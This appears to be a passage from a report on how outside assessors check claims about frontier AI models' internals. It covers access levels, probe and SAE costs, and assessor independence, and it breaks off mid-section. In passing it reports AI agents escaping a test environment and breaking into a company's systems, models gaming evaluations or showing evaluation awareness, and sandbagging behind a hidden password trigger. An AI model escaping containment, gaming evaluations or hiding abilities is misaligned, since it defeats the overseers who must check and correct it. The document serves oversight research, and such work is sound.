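| Read the report and ask questions | The full text, and staff who answer | A conclusion that goes further than the result |
| Re-run the developer's code | Code, data, settings and a machine that holds the weights | A script that loaded the wrong model |
| Choose new prompts | The same, with the right to feed in other texts | A lie probe that responds to length |
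| Read activations | The values at any location the assessor names | A property that is just as readable at a layer where the developer said it was absent |
| Change activations | The right to add, remove or replace values during a run | A feature that the model doesn't use |
| Train a new probe or SAE | Activations for hundreds of texts (probe) or millions of tokens (SAE), and processors to train on | A "deception" feature that disappears with a new seed |
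| Compare checkpoints | Activations from each snapshot | A detector that stopped working after further training |

An assessor can easily write new prompts to check a probe, but also needs someone to run the probe on them and return the scores.

An assessor who can only read a report can still find a weak argument, but not a mistake in the code behind the results. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR had evidence that the public lacks, including five redacted passages and written answers to its questions.

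*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. An assessor with black-box access can send prompts and see outputs, but can't see the model's internal computation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument that there are far too many possible prompts to sample well, so the result depends on which ones the assessor thinks of trying. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that a hidden trigger switches on.

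The password in the sandbagging game is a trigger of this kind. If it were eight random lower-case letters, it would have 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possible values. An assessor who tried a million a day could need about 570 years to find it. Someone who can retrain the model or read its activations can look for the hidden ability without guessing the password.

An assessor who sees only outputs can miss a problem, but internal access may not reveal it either. The sandbagging team had probes and still classified most of the models wrongly, and the three most useful tools in AuditBench needed no activations. The case for internal access is simpler when the developer's claim is about internals. If a developer says that a "deception" feature stayed inactive, an assessor can't check that by prompting the model.

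Assessors can do this work without holding the model's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let outsiders use some internal tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For example, an assessor could send a steering script and get back the steered model's outputs. Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs are other options.

### Two scales for describing an assessment

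Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each adding to the one below, and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | What it allows for an internal finding |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, outputs and written reasoning, for several checkpoints and for variants without safety training | Comparing the finding with behaviour |
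| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the assessor's data, token probabilities, control of sampling | Planting a behaviour in a copy |
| AL3 | Reading and changing activations, gradients, training with a custom loss | Every check in the first table, given code, snapshots and computing power |

The scheme's general overview counts observing activations as "grey-box" access, the middle category, but the list for AL2, which is supposed to be the grey-box level, leaves activations out. A developer could therefore give an assessor everything listed under AL2 without showing them any activations. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for the leading companies. They describe AL3 as experimental and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

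The levels also cover time and information. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. An assessor might re-run a supplied script in a week, but would struggle to train an SAE and test its features.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions. At AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly describe one system. At AAL-2, which they set as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider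 neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet.

An assessment can score high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose an assessor can read and change any activation (AL3 access) but has only the developer's word that the model on the server is the one it will release. The assessor could establish a great deal about the model on the server but offer little assurance about the model that is released. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. Further training of the model would be an obvious reason for a finding based on a probe to lapse.

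### How much access, data and computing power buy

Developers resist giving access, so it would help to know how much an assessor loses without it. Goyal and colleagues measured this on three tasks, using a small neural network as the auditor. They varied the auditor's depth of access to the model, number of queries and number of parameters, and trained it 64 times for every combination. The lowest level of access gave only the model's answer. Higher levels added raw scores or token probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, from the output back towards the input.

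The metric for the second and third tasks was AUROC, the chance that a manipulated answer or a lie gets a higher score than an honest one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Cuts the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cuts it by 0.04–0.10 if the auditor network is large | Cuts it by 0.02–0.10 |
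| Spot manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Raises AUROC from about 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Adds 0.13 with the last hidden layer, then 0.01 or less per layer | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

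The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average f(x) in group 1 − average f(x) in group 0|

Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, a gap of 0.15. An auditor who estimates the gap by counting approvals among two people from each group will typically be off by about 0.49. With 50 people from each, the typical error falls to about 0.10. The auditor can estimate the gap from outputs alone and mainly needs more of them.

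In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query and returns the model's response to another. The team chose a second query that was close to the first but got the opposite answer. An auditor that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped noticeably, probably because that layer keeps information about the input that later layers lose.

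Given that result, an assessor who receives activations from the developer as a file in an evidence package can test whether they fit the stated prompts. However, the simulated developer in the study sent real activations from the wrong input, and the study did not test a developer that forged activations to fit the query. Goyal and colleagues expect forging activations across many layers to be harder than changing an answer.

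To detect lies, the auditor learned from transcripts in which a prompt had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. Its AUROC averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to the layer nearest the output. With both 3,000 transcripts and that layer, it reached 0.98. A developer who won't open the whole model could therefore offer just that layer. The trade-off between data and access depends on the model, though. For Mistral, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for having no hidden layers.

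These results are for the kind of lie the auditor had learned from. On other kinds, its average AUROC with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one set, the model chose a different answer from its usual one because the user had harmful intent. On that set, the auditor did best with token probabilities and got worse as it gained access to hidden layers, ending near chance at 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. When the auditor had access to hidden layers, more transcripts also usually made it slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar kinds of lie.

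Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie. Hidden layers carry more detail about the training situation than a summary of token probabilities does, so they give the auditor more to overfit to. Assessors therefore have good reason to test a detector on several kinds of lie before negotiating for access to more layers.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that assessors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another, since a backdoor may stay hidden from someone who has the full training data but only black-box access. The fairness task supports Goyal and colleagues, but the manipulation task supports Charnock and colleagues, because no number of queries made up for seeing only the model's answers.

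The study's trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test examples, so they overstate how well every combination performs. The auditor could read activations but not change them, so the study didn't test what ablation or steering would add. It also measured only what an auditor needs to detect lies from scratch. An assessor checking a developer's claim about layer 20 needs access to layer 20, even if the last layer would make an equally good lie detector.

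### What developers now allow

In the first half of 2026, before companies let assessors work inside them, METR had some of the better access arrangements. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning, and approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR (2026) had similar access through an interface when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Neither account lists activations among what METR received.

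In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. Goyal and colleagues add that the investigation covered seven questions agreed in advance, that the researchers could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information.

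The researchers could therefore study what the agents had written, but could not give the main model a new prompt or change its activations to test an explanation of its behaviour. They also had too much material to read, and acknowledged in their report that they had delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these analysis agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong or overconfident. To repeat such an analysis, a second team would need the analysis agents' instructions and outputs as well as the original logs.

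When METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication. Those terms changed in October. Reuters reported on 15 October that Anthropic could no longer veto METR's findings, though it could require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute the redactions publicly without revealing what they cover. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture.

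This is the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. Reuters does not say whether any tier includes activations, though access equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams might well include them.

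The day before, METR had published its own proposals, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divide the work into three subjects: a developer's internal incidents and whether training may hide worse ones, whether internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. It also said that assessors running independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee doing similar work. An assessor with this access could repeat most internal analyses.

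OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. The individual terms are narrower, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

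| Assessment | Access | Model internals in the reported terms | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, seven agreed questions | No; could not query the main model | Published, with redactions at OpenAI's choice |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of internal risk teams | Not mentioned, and architecture off limits | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
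| METR at OpenAI | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records of one large training run | Not mentioned | OpenAI's publication protocol applies |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data | Not mentioned | Two reports; OpenAI can request redaction of confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, raw written reasoning and selected internal tests | Not mentioned | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |
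| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who help monitor and debug training runs | Yes, with Goodfire's own platform | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Of the four assessors at OpenAI, only Goodfire has an announced role in examining model internals. The other three may have more access than the table shows. Transluce, for example, can use some of its own tools on the models and ask for more access, and it will report what OpenAI refuses.

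The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem for interpretability. The readings in Anthropic's Opus 5 card came from an earlier snapshot of the model. If Anthropic applied Transluce's rule to unreleased snapshots, an assessor could repeat those readings but couldn't tell the public whether they got the same results.

### Secrecy, independence and money

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit assessors' access. Charnock and colleagues point out that token probabilities can reveal a model's size, and that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct part of the model or even its weights. An assessor who works for several companies may also unintentionally pass ideas from one to another. Attackers target assessors too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers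 reached nothing sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. Temporary accounts, logs of every operation and work on the developer's premises would reduce the risk. But these measures would not settle what to do with information that is both a trade secret and relevant to safety. According to one of Reuters' sources, such information leads to disputes and redactions.

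One compromise is to give the full report to a smaller audience. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI. The committee can act on a bad result, but it would need its own experts to check a finding about the model's internals.

Critics of the OpenAI pilots think the company keeps too much control. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company can approve members of the assessment team and choose which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, a safety researcher, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help assessors find their blind spots and that nobody has access to OpenAI's internal chat system. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to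 deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Interviews matter for interpretability because staff know things the report leaves out. An engineer might mention that ten probes failed before the eleventh worked. Under Apollo Research's terms, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own constraints an essential part of the agreement. The right matters because readers who know that the assessor couldn't establish how many probes failed can give the result less weight.

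METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Without fees, an assessor has one less reason to please the company. But companies also give METR free access and tokens for its research, and they decide which assessors to let in next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing all financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a company and its auditor. Unfavourable reviews such as METR's verdict in May show that an assessor can depend on a company for access and still criticise it.

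Goodfire's role is harder to defend as independent assessment because the company sells interpretability tools, will use its own platform at OpenAI, and will help OpenAI's researchers fix the problems it finds. Thezvi welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Thezvi also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

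Having Goodfire on site is useful because its staff know the faults of their own tool, and because engineers test a finding in practice when they use it to repair a training run. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in the platform appearing reliable, and if it helps fix a model, it will later be judging its own repair. Its findings would be more convincing if someone else measured the platform's detection and false-alarm rates, and if a second team could reach the main conclusions with different tools.

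### A circuit without an architecture

A model's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each contains and how they connect. An assessor can check many findings about a model's internals without knowing its architecture. Anthropic, for example, said only that its Opus 4.6 SAE was about two thirds of the way through the model. An assessor could also train a probe at a point labeled "location B" without knowing how many layers come before it.

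A circuit is a list of parts of the architecture, so a redaction does more damage. Anyone who knows the layout of GPT-2 small can work out where its 32,491 connections come from. It has 12 layers, numbered l = 0 to 11, and each contains 12 attention heads and one MLP block. A head has three separate inputs, each of which can read the original text or any of the 13 components in every earlier layer. An MLP block has one input, which can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output can read everything:

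heads: 12 × 3 × Σ(1 + 13l) = 31,320

MLP blocks: Σ(13 + 13l) = 1,014

final output: 1 + 12 × 13 = 157

The same calculation for a model with 24 layers of 16 heads gives 231,877 connections. A circuit of 10,000 connections is nearly a third of the smaller model and about 4% of the larger one. If the developer withholds the layout, outsiders can't tell whether such a circuit isolates a mechanism or includes much of the model, and they can't calculate how much two circuits would overlap by chance.

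If a developer shows the layout to the assessor and removes it only from the published report, the assessor can repeat the analysis, but readers have to trust the assessor. Under the terms Reuters describes, METR doesn't see the layout at all. Anthropic's staff would have to run any circuit analysis for METR, which could check little beyond the scores the staff reported.

A developer could give an assessor more access without revealing the model's design. It could label every connection with a random number, state how many there are, and let the assessor keep, remove or replace any set of them on the developer's server. The assessor could then test whether the circuit does the task, vary the measure and the ablation method, and compare the circuit with random ones of the same size. As a control, the developer could also provide a copy of the model with random weights through the same interface.

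The numbering would only weakly disguise the model's layout. The total number of components narrows down the possible layouts, and a patient assessor could work out the order of the layers, because changing a component affects only those after it. A contract would have to protect the details that the numbering doesn't hide. The developer would also need to mark each connection as early, middle or late in the model. Otherwise the assessor could confirm that the circuit works but couldn't check a claim in the developer's report that it lies in the early layers.

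## The cost of checking the largest models

An assessor with permission to read and change every activation still needs enough processors to run the model, storage for the results, and software that can access the activations. A laptop is enough for GPT-2 small. For the largest models, the cost depends mostly on which check the assessor chooses. Running a few probes can cost a few dollars, while training a large SAE for every layer is probably too expensive for any outside assessor.

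### An illustrative budget

Suppose a model has 100 layers and represents each token at each layer as a list of 16,384 numbers. The model is invented, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has the same width and 126 layers. Storing the activations for one billion tokens, at two bytes per number, takes

10⁹ × 100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 petabytes

or 33 terabytes (TB) for a single layer. An SAE for one layer needs an encoder weight and a decoder weight for every pairing of a feature with a number in the list. With 16 million features, that makes

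2 × 16,000,000 × 16,384 ≈ 520 billion weights

A standard model of this shape has roughly 12 × 100 × 16,384², or 320 billion, weights, so the SAE for one layer would be larger than the whole model. As a rule of thumb, running a network takes two operations per weight for each token, and training it takes six. Training this SAE on the billion tokens would therefore take about five times as much computation as running the model on them, though software that skips inactive features can reduce this.

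A billion tokens may also be too few. Training would include only about ten examples of a feature active on one token in 100 million, and some features that matter for safety may be that rare.

| Work on the illustrative model | New weights to train | Data to keep for one billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One linear probe on one layer | 16,385 | 4 gigabytes of scores |
| Recording one layer | None | 33 TB |
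| Recording every layer | None | 3.3 petabytes |
| SAE with 16 million features on one layer | 520 billion | 33 TB |
| The same kind of SAE on every layer | 52 trillion | 3.3 petabytes |

The assessor can avoid the storage by training the SAE while the model runs and discarding the activations after use. But the assessor then has to run the model again for each new seed or setting, and train several SAEs to test whether features recur.

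The work required for a circuit search grows even faster with model size. If each layer has 128 attention heads, the counting method that gives 32,491 connections for GPT-2 small gives about 246 million. Patching each one separately on 100 prompts would take 24.6 billion runs, or more than nine months at 1,000 runs a second. An assessor would have to use gradient estimates instead, and in the larger Pythia models these produced circuits that kept little of the model's accuracy.

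### The largest published dictionaries

In 2024, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models were closed, so outsiders could not repeat the work. SAEs released later for open models have fewer features, but anyone can test them.

The most extensive release is Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. To produce it, Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights, but did not report the total compute. The first Gemma Scope needed about a fifth as much storage, and Google DeepMind (2024) reported that it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

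Those 110 petabytes covered five models, the largest of which has only 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features for every layer, but million-feature dictionaries for only four layers in each model. In the 27-billion-parameter model, whose lists have 5,376 numbers, a million-feature SAE has about 11 billion weights, or 2% as many as the illustrative one. For some layers, the collection also includes SAEs trained from different random seeds, which the first Gemma Scope lacked.

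Tools that span layers need more computing resources than single-layer tools. A *cross-layer transcoder* learns to imitate the MLP blocks of all layers together, and researchers use it to build attribution graphs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one, so a 100-layer model needs 5,050 sets of decoder weights instead of the 100 that separate transcoders would need. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and one billion parameters. Assessors of the 27-billion-parameter model can build graphs from single-layer transcoders, but in the smaller models such graphs needed more features than cross-layer graphs to account for the same share of the output.

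Work on larger models usually covers one or two layers. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and described them as the first public SAEs for a model of that scale. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes later work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. Recording one layer for three billion tokens took about 33 TB after compression. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines needed six hours.

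That comes to about 480 GPU-hours, or $1,400 at an assumed price of $3 per hour. A small organisation with the right software can therefore afford to record one layer of a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire does not give the size of the SAE it then trained or what the training cost.

### Why a large model is hard to read

The first obstacle is memory. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) notes that a model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte in 16-bit format, while the high-end GPUs used in the paper hold about 80 gigabytes each. Engineers therefore divide each layer among several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of the layer's output, and the GPUs then add the parts together. Values recorded before this addition are incomplete. Afterward, every GPU holds the same output, so an analyst who records from all of them gets duplicates.

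Goodfire recorded activations just after the addition at the end of the layer, so it did not have to join fragments. That works well for training an SAE, but someone studying a single attention head would need activations from inside the layer.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert processes only some of the tokens. Suppose a layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them. An average expert handles one token in 32, so an analyst who wants a million examples from it has to run 32 million tokens. A recording made at the end of the layer does not show which experts handled a token, so the analyst has to save the router's choices separately. Patching is also harder to interpret, because a changed activation can make the router pick different experts, and part of the measured effect may come from that switch. Public dictionaries exist for such models, including an SAE with about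 128,000 features that Alibaba's Qwen team released for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang runs large models quickly for many users, but it normally returns text and token probabilities and discards the activations. It also joins tokens from many requests into one list and cuts long prompts into pieces. If three texts have 5, 3 and 4 tokens, the program processes a list of 12, and the analyst has to work out that the seventh entry is the second token of the second text. A mistake would attach activations to the wrong text without stopping the program, and a good probe could then appear useless.

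Goodfire modified SGLang to copy activations out in the background and label each one with its text and position. It also saved time by running the model on finished texts, because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel but has to generate new tokens one at a time.

Agents produce very long texts. At one layer of the illustrative model, each token takes up 32 kilobytes, so a transcript of two million tokens takes up 66 gigabytes, and a billion-token budget covers only 500 such transcripts. A model usually cannot take in two million tokens at once, so agent software may summarise or drop earlier material as it goes. A faithful replay therefore needs a record of exactly what the model received at each step. A probe that wrongly flags one token in 100,000 would raise about 20 false alarms in every transcript of that length, so alarm thresholds also have to change.

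### Sending the experiment to the model

NNsight, a free programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service, let people experiment on a large open model without loading it themselves. One of the examples from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues changes three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B so that the model continues "The truth is the" with a word like "lie" instead of "truth". When NDIF runs the experiment, it works like this:

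1. The researcher writes a few lines of Python that give the prompt, set the three neurons to 10 at the last token, and mark the model's output for saving.
2. NNsight converts the code into an *intervention graph*, a list of operations and of the places in the model where they read or change values.
3. It sends the graph and the prompt to NDIF as a text-based file. The researcher never receives the weights.
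4. NDIF already has the model loaded. If the model is split across GPUs, each one receives the whole graph and applies it to its own part.
5. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked, in this case the scores for the next token.

Returning only the marked values saves a lot of time. At 60 megabytes per second, the connection speed in one of the team's tests, the 33 TB from one layer of the illustrative model would take more than six days to transfer. If the server applied a probe and returned only its scores, the transfer would take about a minute.

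The graph leaves the loaded model unchanged, so many researchers can share one copy. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for remote experiments, lets researchers run any code they like. This makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own.

Recording the intervention graph also helps with re-runs, because a second analyst can execute exactly the same operations. The hardware or batch may still differ, which can cause small numerical differences.

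In April 2026, NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, listed Llama 3.1 405B as the service's largest model. NDIF also hosts DeepSeek-R1 models, a name used for both the full 671-billion-parameter model and much smaller ones trained to imitate it. A European counterpart, described in *eDIF* (2025), runs requests in order of arrival on NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPUs. Each GPU has 48 gigabytes of memory, so Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format would need at least 17 for its weights alone.

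Neither service offers closed models such as Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could adopt the same design without revealing their weights, and their server code is free to use. The assessor would still depend on the developer to load the right model. The developer would also see each experiment before running it, and could learn which behaviours the assessor was looking for. An audit inside a secure enclave would avoid both problems, but nobody has yet shown one working on a model of this size.

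### Cheaper checks and what they miss

Sampling transcripts reduces every other cost in proportion, but it can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in one transcript in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 26% chance of including it. Sampling tokens within a transcript is riskier. If a deceptive passage takes up 200 tokens of a two-million-token transcript, 50 randomly chosen tokens have a 0.5% chance of including any of it.

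A better plan is to run a low-compute probe over every token and save the compute-intensive analysis for transcripts it flags. The assessor should add some unflagged transcripts chosen at random, because it cannot estimate how much the probe misses from flagged ones alone. For the check to be independent, the assessor should draw the sample itself. The developer could first publish a hash of the full list of transcripts, which would prevent it from removing awkward cases later, though not from leaving them off the list to begin with.

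**Examining one layer** cuts storage by 99% in the illustrative model but saves much less computing, because the model still has to run the first 66 layers to reach layer 67. The choice of layer also limits what the assessor can find, and a developer who has looked at every layer can offer the one with the most reassuring result. The assessor can reduce this risk by picking one more layer after the developer submits its finding. Another compromise is to train one dictionary on several layers, as McDougall and colleagues did with layers about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each Gemma 3 model.

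**Probes** are by far the cheapest tool. *vLLM-Lens* presents an add-on for vLLM, published in a UK government code repository, that reads and changes activations while the model runs. Its developers tested three lie-detecting probes on 371 role-play examples. The test took under four and a half minutes on 16 GPUs for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and about two minutes on two GPUs for Gemma 3 27B. The Kimi run used about 1.2 GPU-hours, which comes to less than $4 at the price assumed above, though this may not include loading the model.

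In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the add-on slowed vLLM by only about 20% and was 8 to 45 times faster than three existing tools, including TransformerLens. However, its developers had tuned it on the cluster they used for the comparison, and they expect a new version of NNsight to match its speed on a single machine. The add-on works only on the activations passed from one layer to the next, so it can't trace a circuit through individual attention heads.

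A probe still detects only what someone has thought to look for, and putting more resources into the probe itself does little to change this. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors with between 1,200 and 30,000 parameters, and the 25-fold increase in size raised average AUROC on unfamiliar kinds of lie by only 0.03. Adding more examples of the familiar lie became harmful only after about 560 transcripts.

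Reusing the developer's SAE saves the assessor from training hundreds of billions of weights, but any features missing from it will be missing from the assessment too. If the SAE has no feature for concealing a failed test, both the developer and the assessor will miss that behavior. The assessor can test a feature's label by measuring its recall on cases the developer has not seen, but this does not reveal missing features.

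A second dictionary takes less compute to produce if training starts from an existing SAE. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues adapted the SAEs they had trained on the base models. When they started a multi-layer dictionary from single-layer SAEs, its features still resembled the originals fairly closely after training. Agreement between an adapted dictionary and its original is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between SAEs trained from separate random starts.

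Some assessors may not be able to run the model at all. For DeepSeek R1, Goodfire published a database of the texts on which each feature is most active. An assessor can use it to check whether a feature's label fits those texts. But it doesn't show the texts on which a "deception" feature should have been active and wasn't, and an assessor needs those to check a negative finding.

Reuse also works better with files than with hosted services. According to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, Goodfire retired the demo and API for its SAE for that model in February 2026. Analyses that relied on the API would now be impossible to repeat if Goodfire had not also released the SAE itself, as described in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia lists the SAE alongside others for open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss.

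Using AI agents as analysts is hard to avoid at this scale. Labelling 16 million features at two minutes each would take a person about 530,000 hours. Reading one transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, would take about 100 hours at a normal pace. McDougall and colleagues used a language model both to label features and to score the labels, and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on agents for much of their reading.

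Using a model as the analyst makes the assessment less independent, especially when the analyst comes from the same family as the model under assessment. It also lets errors through when nobody reads the output closely enough to catch them. People can estimate how common those errors are. Checking 400 randomly chosen labels at two minutes each takes about 13 hours and gives the error rate to within five percentage points. The error rate may be different for rare, safety-related features, so they need a sample of their own.

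### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

The cheapest option is to study a small model and assume that the large one works the same way. Much of the field's evidence comes from small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used only models scoring below 40% on MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

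Methods seem to carry over to larger models, at least in the sense that they still run and produce usable results. In 2023, Anthropic demonstrated SAEs on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Goodfire has since used an SAE to steer the written reasoning of Kimi K2 Thinking. Some broad patterns also recur across models. For example, Goyal and colleagues tested four language models for lies, and reading more than the last hidden layer helped slightly in three of them.

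The details varied more, and size does not explain the variation. When the lie detector used only the text of the replies, its best AUROC was 0.78 for Mistral and 0.91 for Gemma, the two smallest of the four models. An assessor who worked out how much access was needed for one of them and assumed the same for the other would have been wrong, although the two are nearly the same size.

Specific findings are less likely to transfer. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, gamed evaluations and that Kimi K2.5 showed awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same behaviour in smaller models. A small model that never shows this awareness can't be used to measure how well a probe detects it. Circuit overlap and exact patching also got worse on some larger models.

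Steering procedures that work on other models can fail on DeepSeek R1. Goodfire usually begins steering at the first token of a response, but with R1 it had to wait until the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. Increasing the strength of some features also made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output broke down, whereas other models typically become fixated on the feature and then incoherent.

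An assessor who used the standard recipe on R1 could therefore have wrongly concluded that a feature had no effect, when the steering had actually started too early or been too strong. Goodfire had not seen either problem in models without long reasoning, so the cause may be R1's training rather than its size. The assessor faces the same difficulty either way, because the largest models are usually also trained differently from small ones.

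Small models are still useful for rejecting bad tools, because repeating the analysis with many seeds, settings and planted behaviours takes little compute. A series of sizes is more informative than a single small model. The Gemma 3 family, which has public SAEs, ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. If a probe's detection rate stays steady across that range, that is some reason to expect the probe to work on a larger model. But a trillion-parameter model is 37 times the size of the largest Gemma 3 model, and testing the probe directly on it may take only an hour or two of GPU time if the assessor has labelled examples and access to the model's activations.

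## What the written evidence must contain, and what standards and laws require

Most people who rely on an interpretability finding will see only a written report that cites the experiment. Yoo tested how the evidence given to a report's writer changes the report. Yoo used policy documents because a reviewer can check a claim about a document against its text.

### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

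Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, acted as the auditor and wrote the reports. It received 60 passages from AI laws and policies, one at a time. For each passage, it had to identify the main issues and who must do what, quote the words that supported each finding, cite entries from an evidence package, and note its uncertainty. Yoo tested each passage with ten kinds of evidence package, keeping the instructions and auditor the same, which produced 600 reports.

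Four of the packages matter most here. The first held surface evidence, which was key sentences from the passage with short notes. The second held internal evidence from another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage: labelled SAE features, the words predicted from its middle layers, the effects of steering, and written guesses at what the activations meant. The third combined the two. The fourth held internal evidence from a different passage in the usual format, and the auditor was not told about the switch.

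Human reviewers wrote a reference answer for each passage without seeing any reports. They then scored the 240 reports from these four packages on a scale of 1 to 5.

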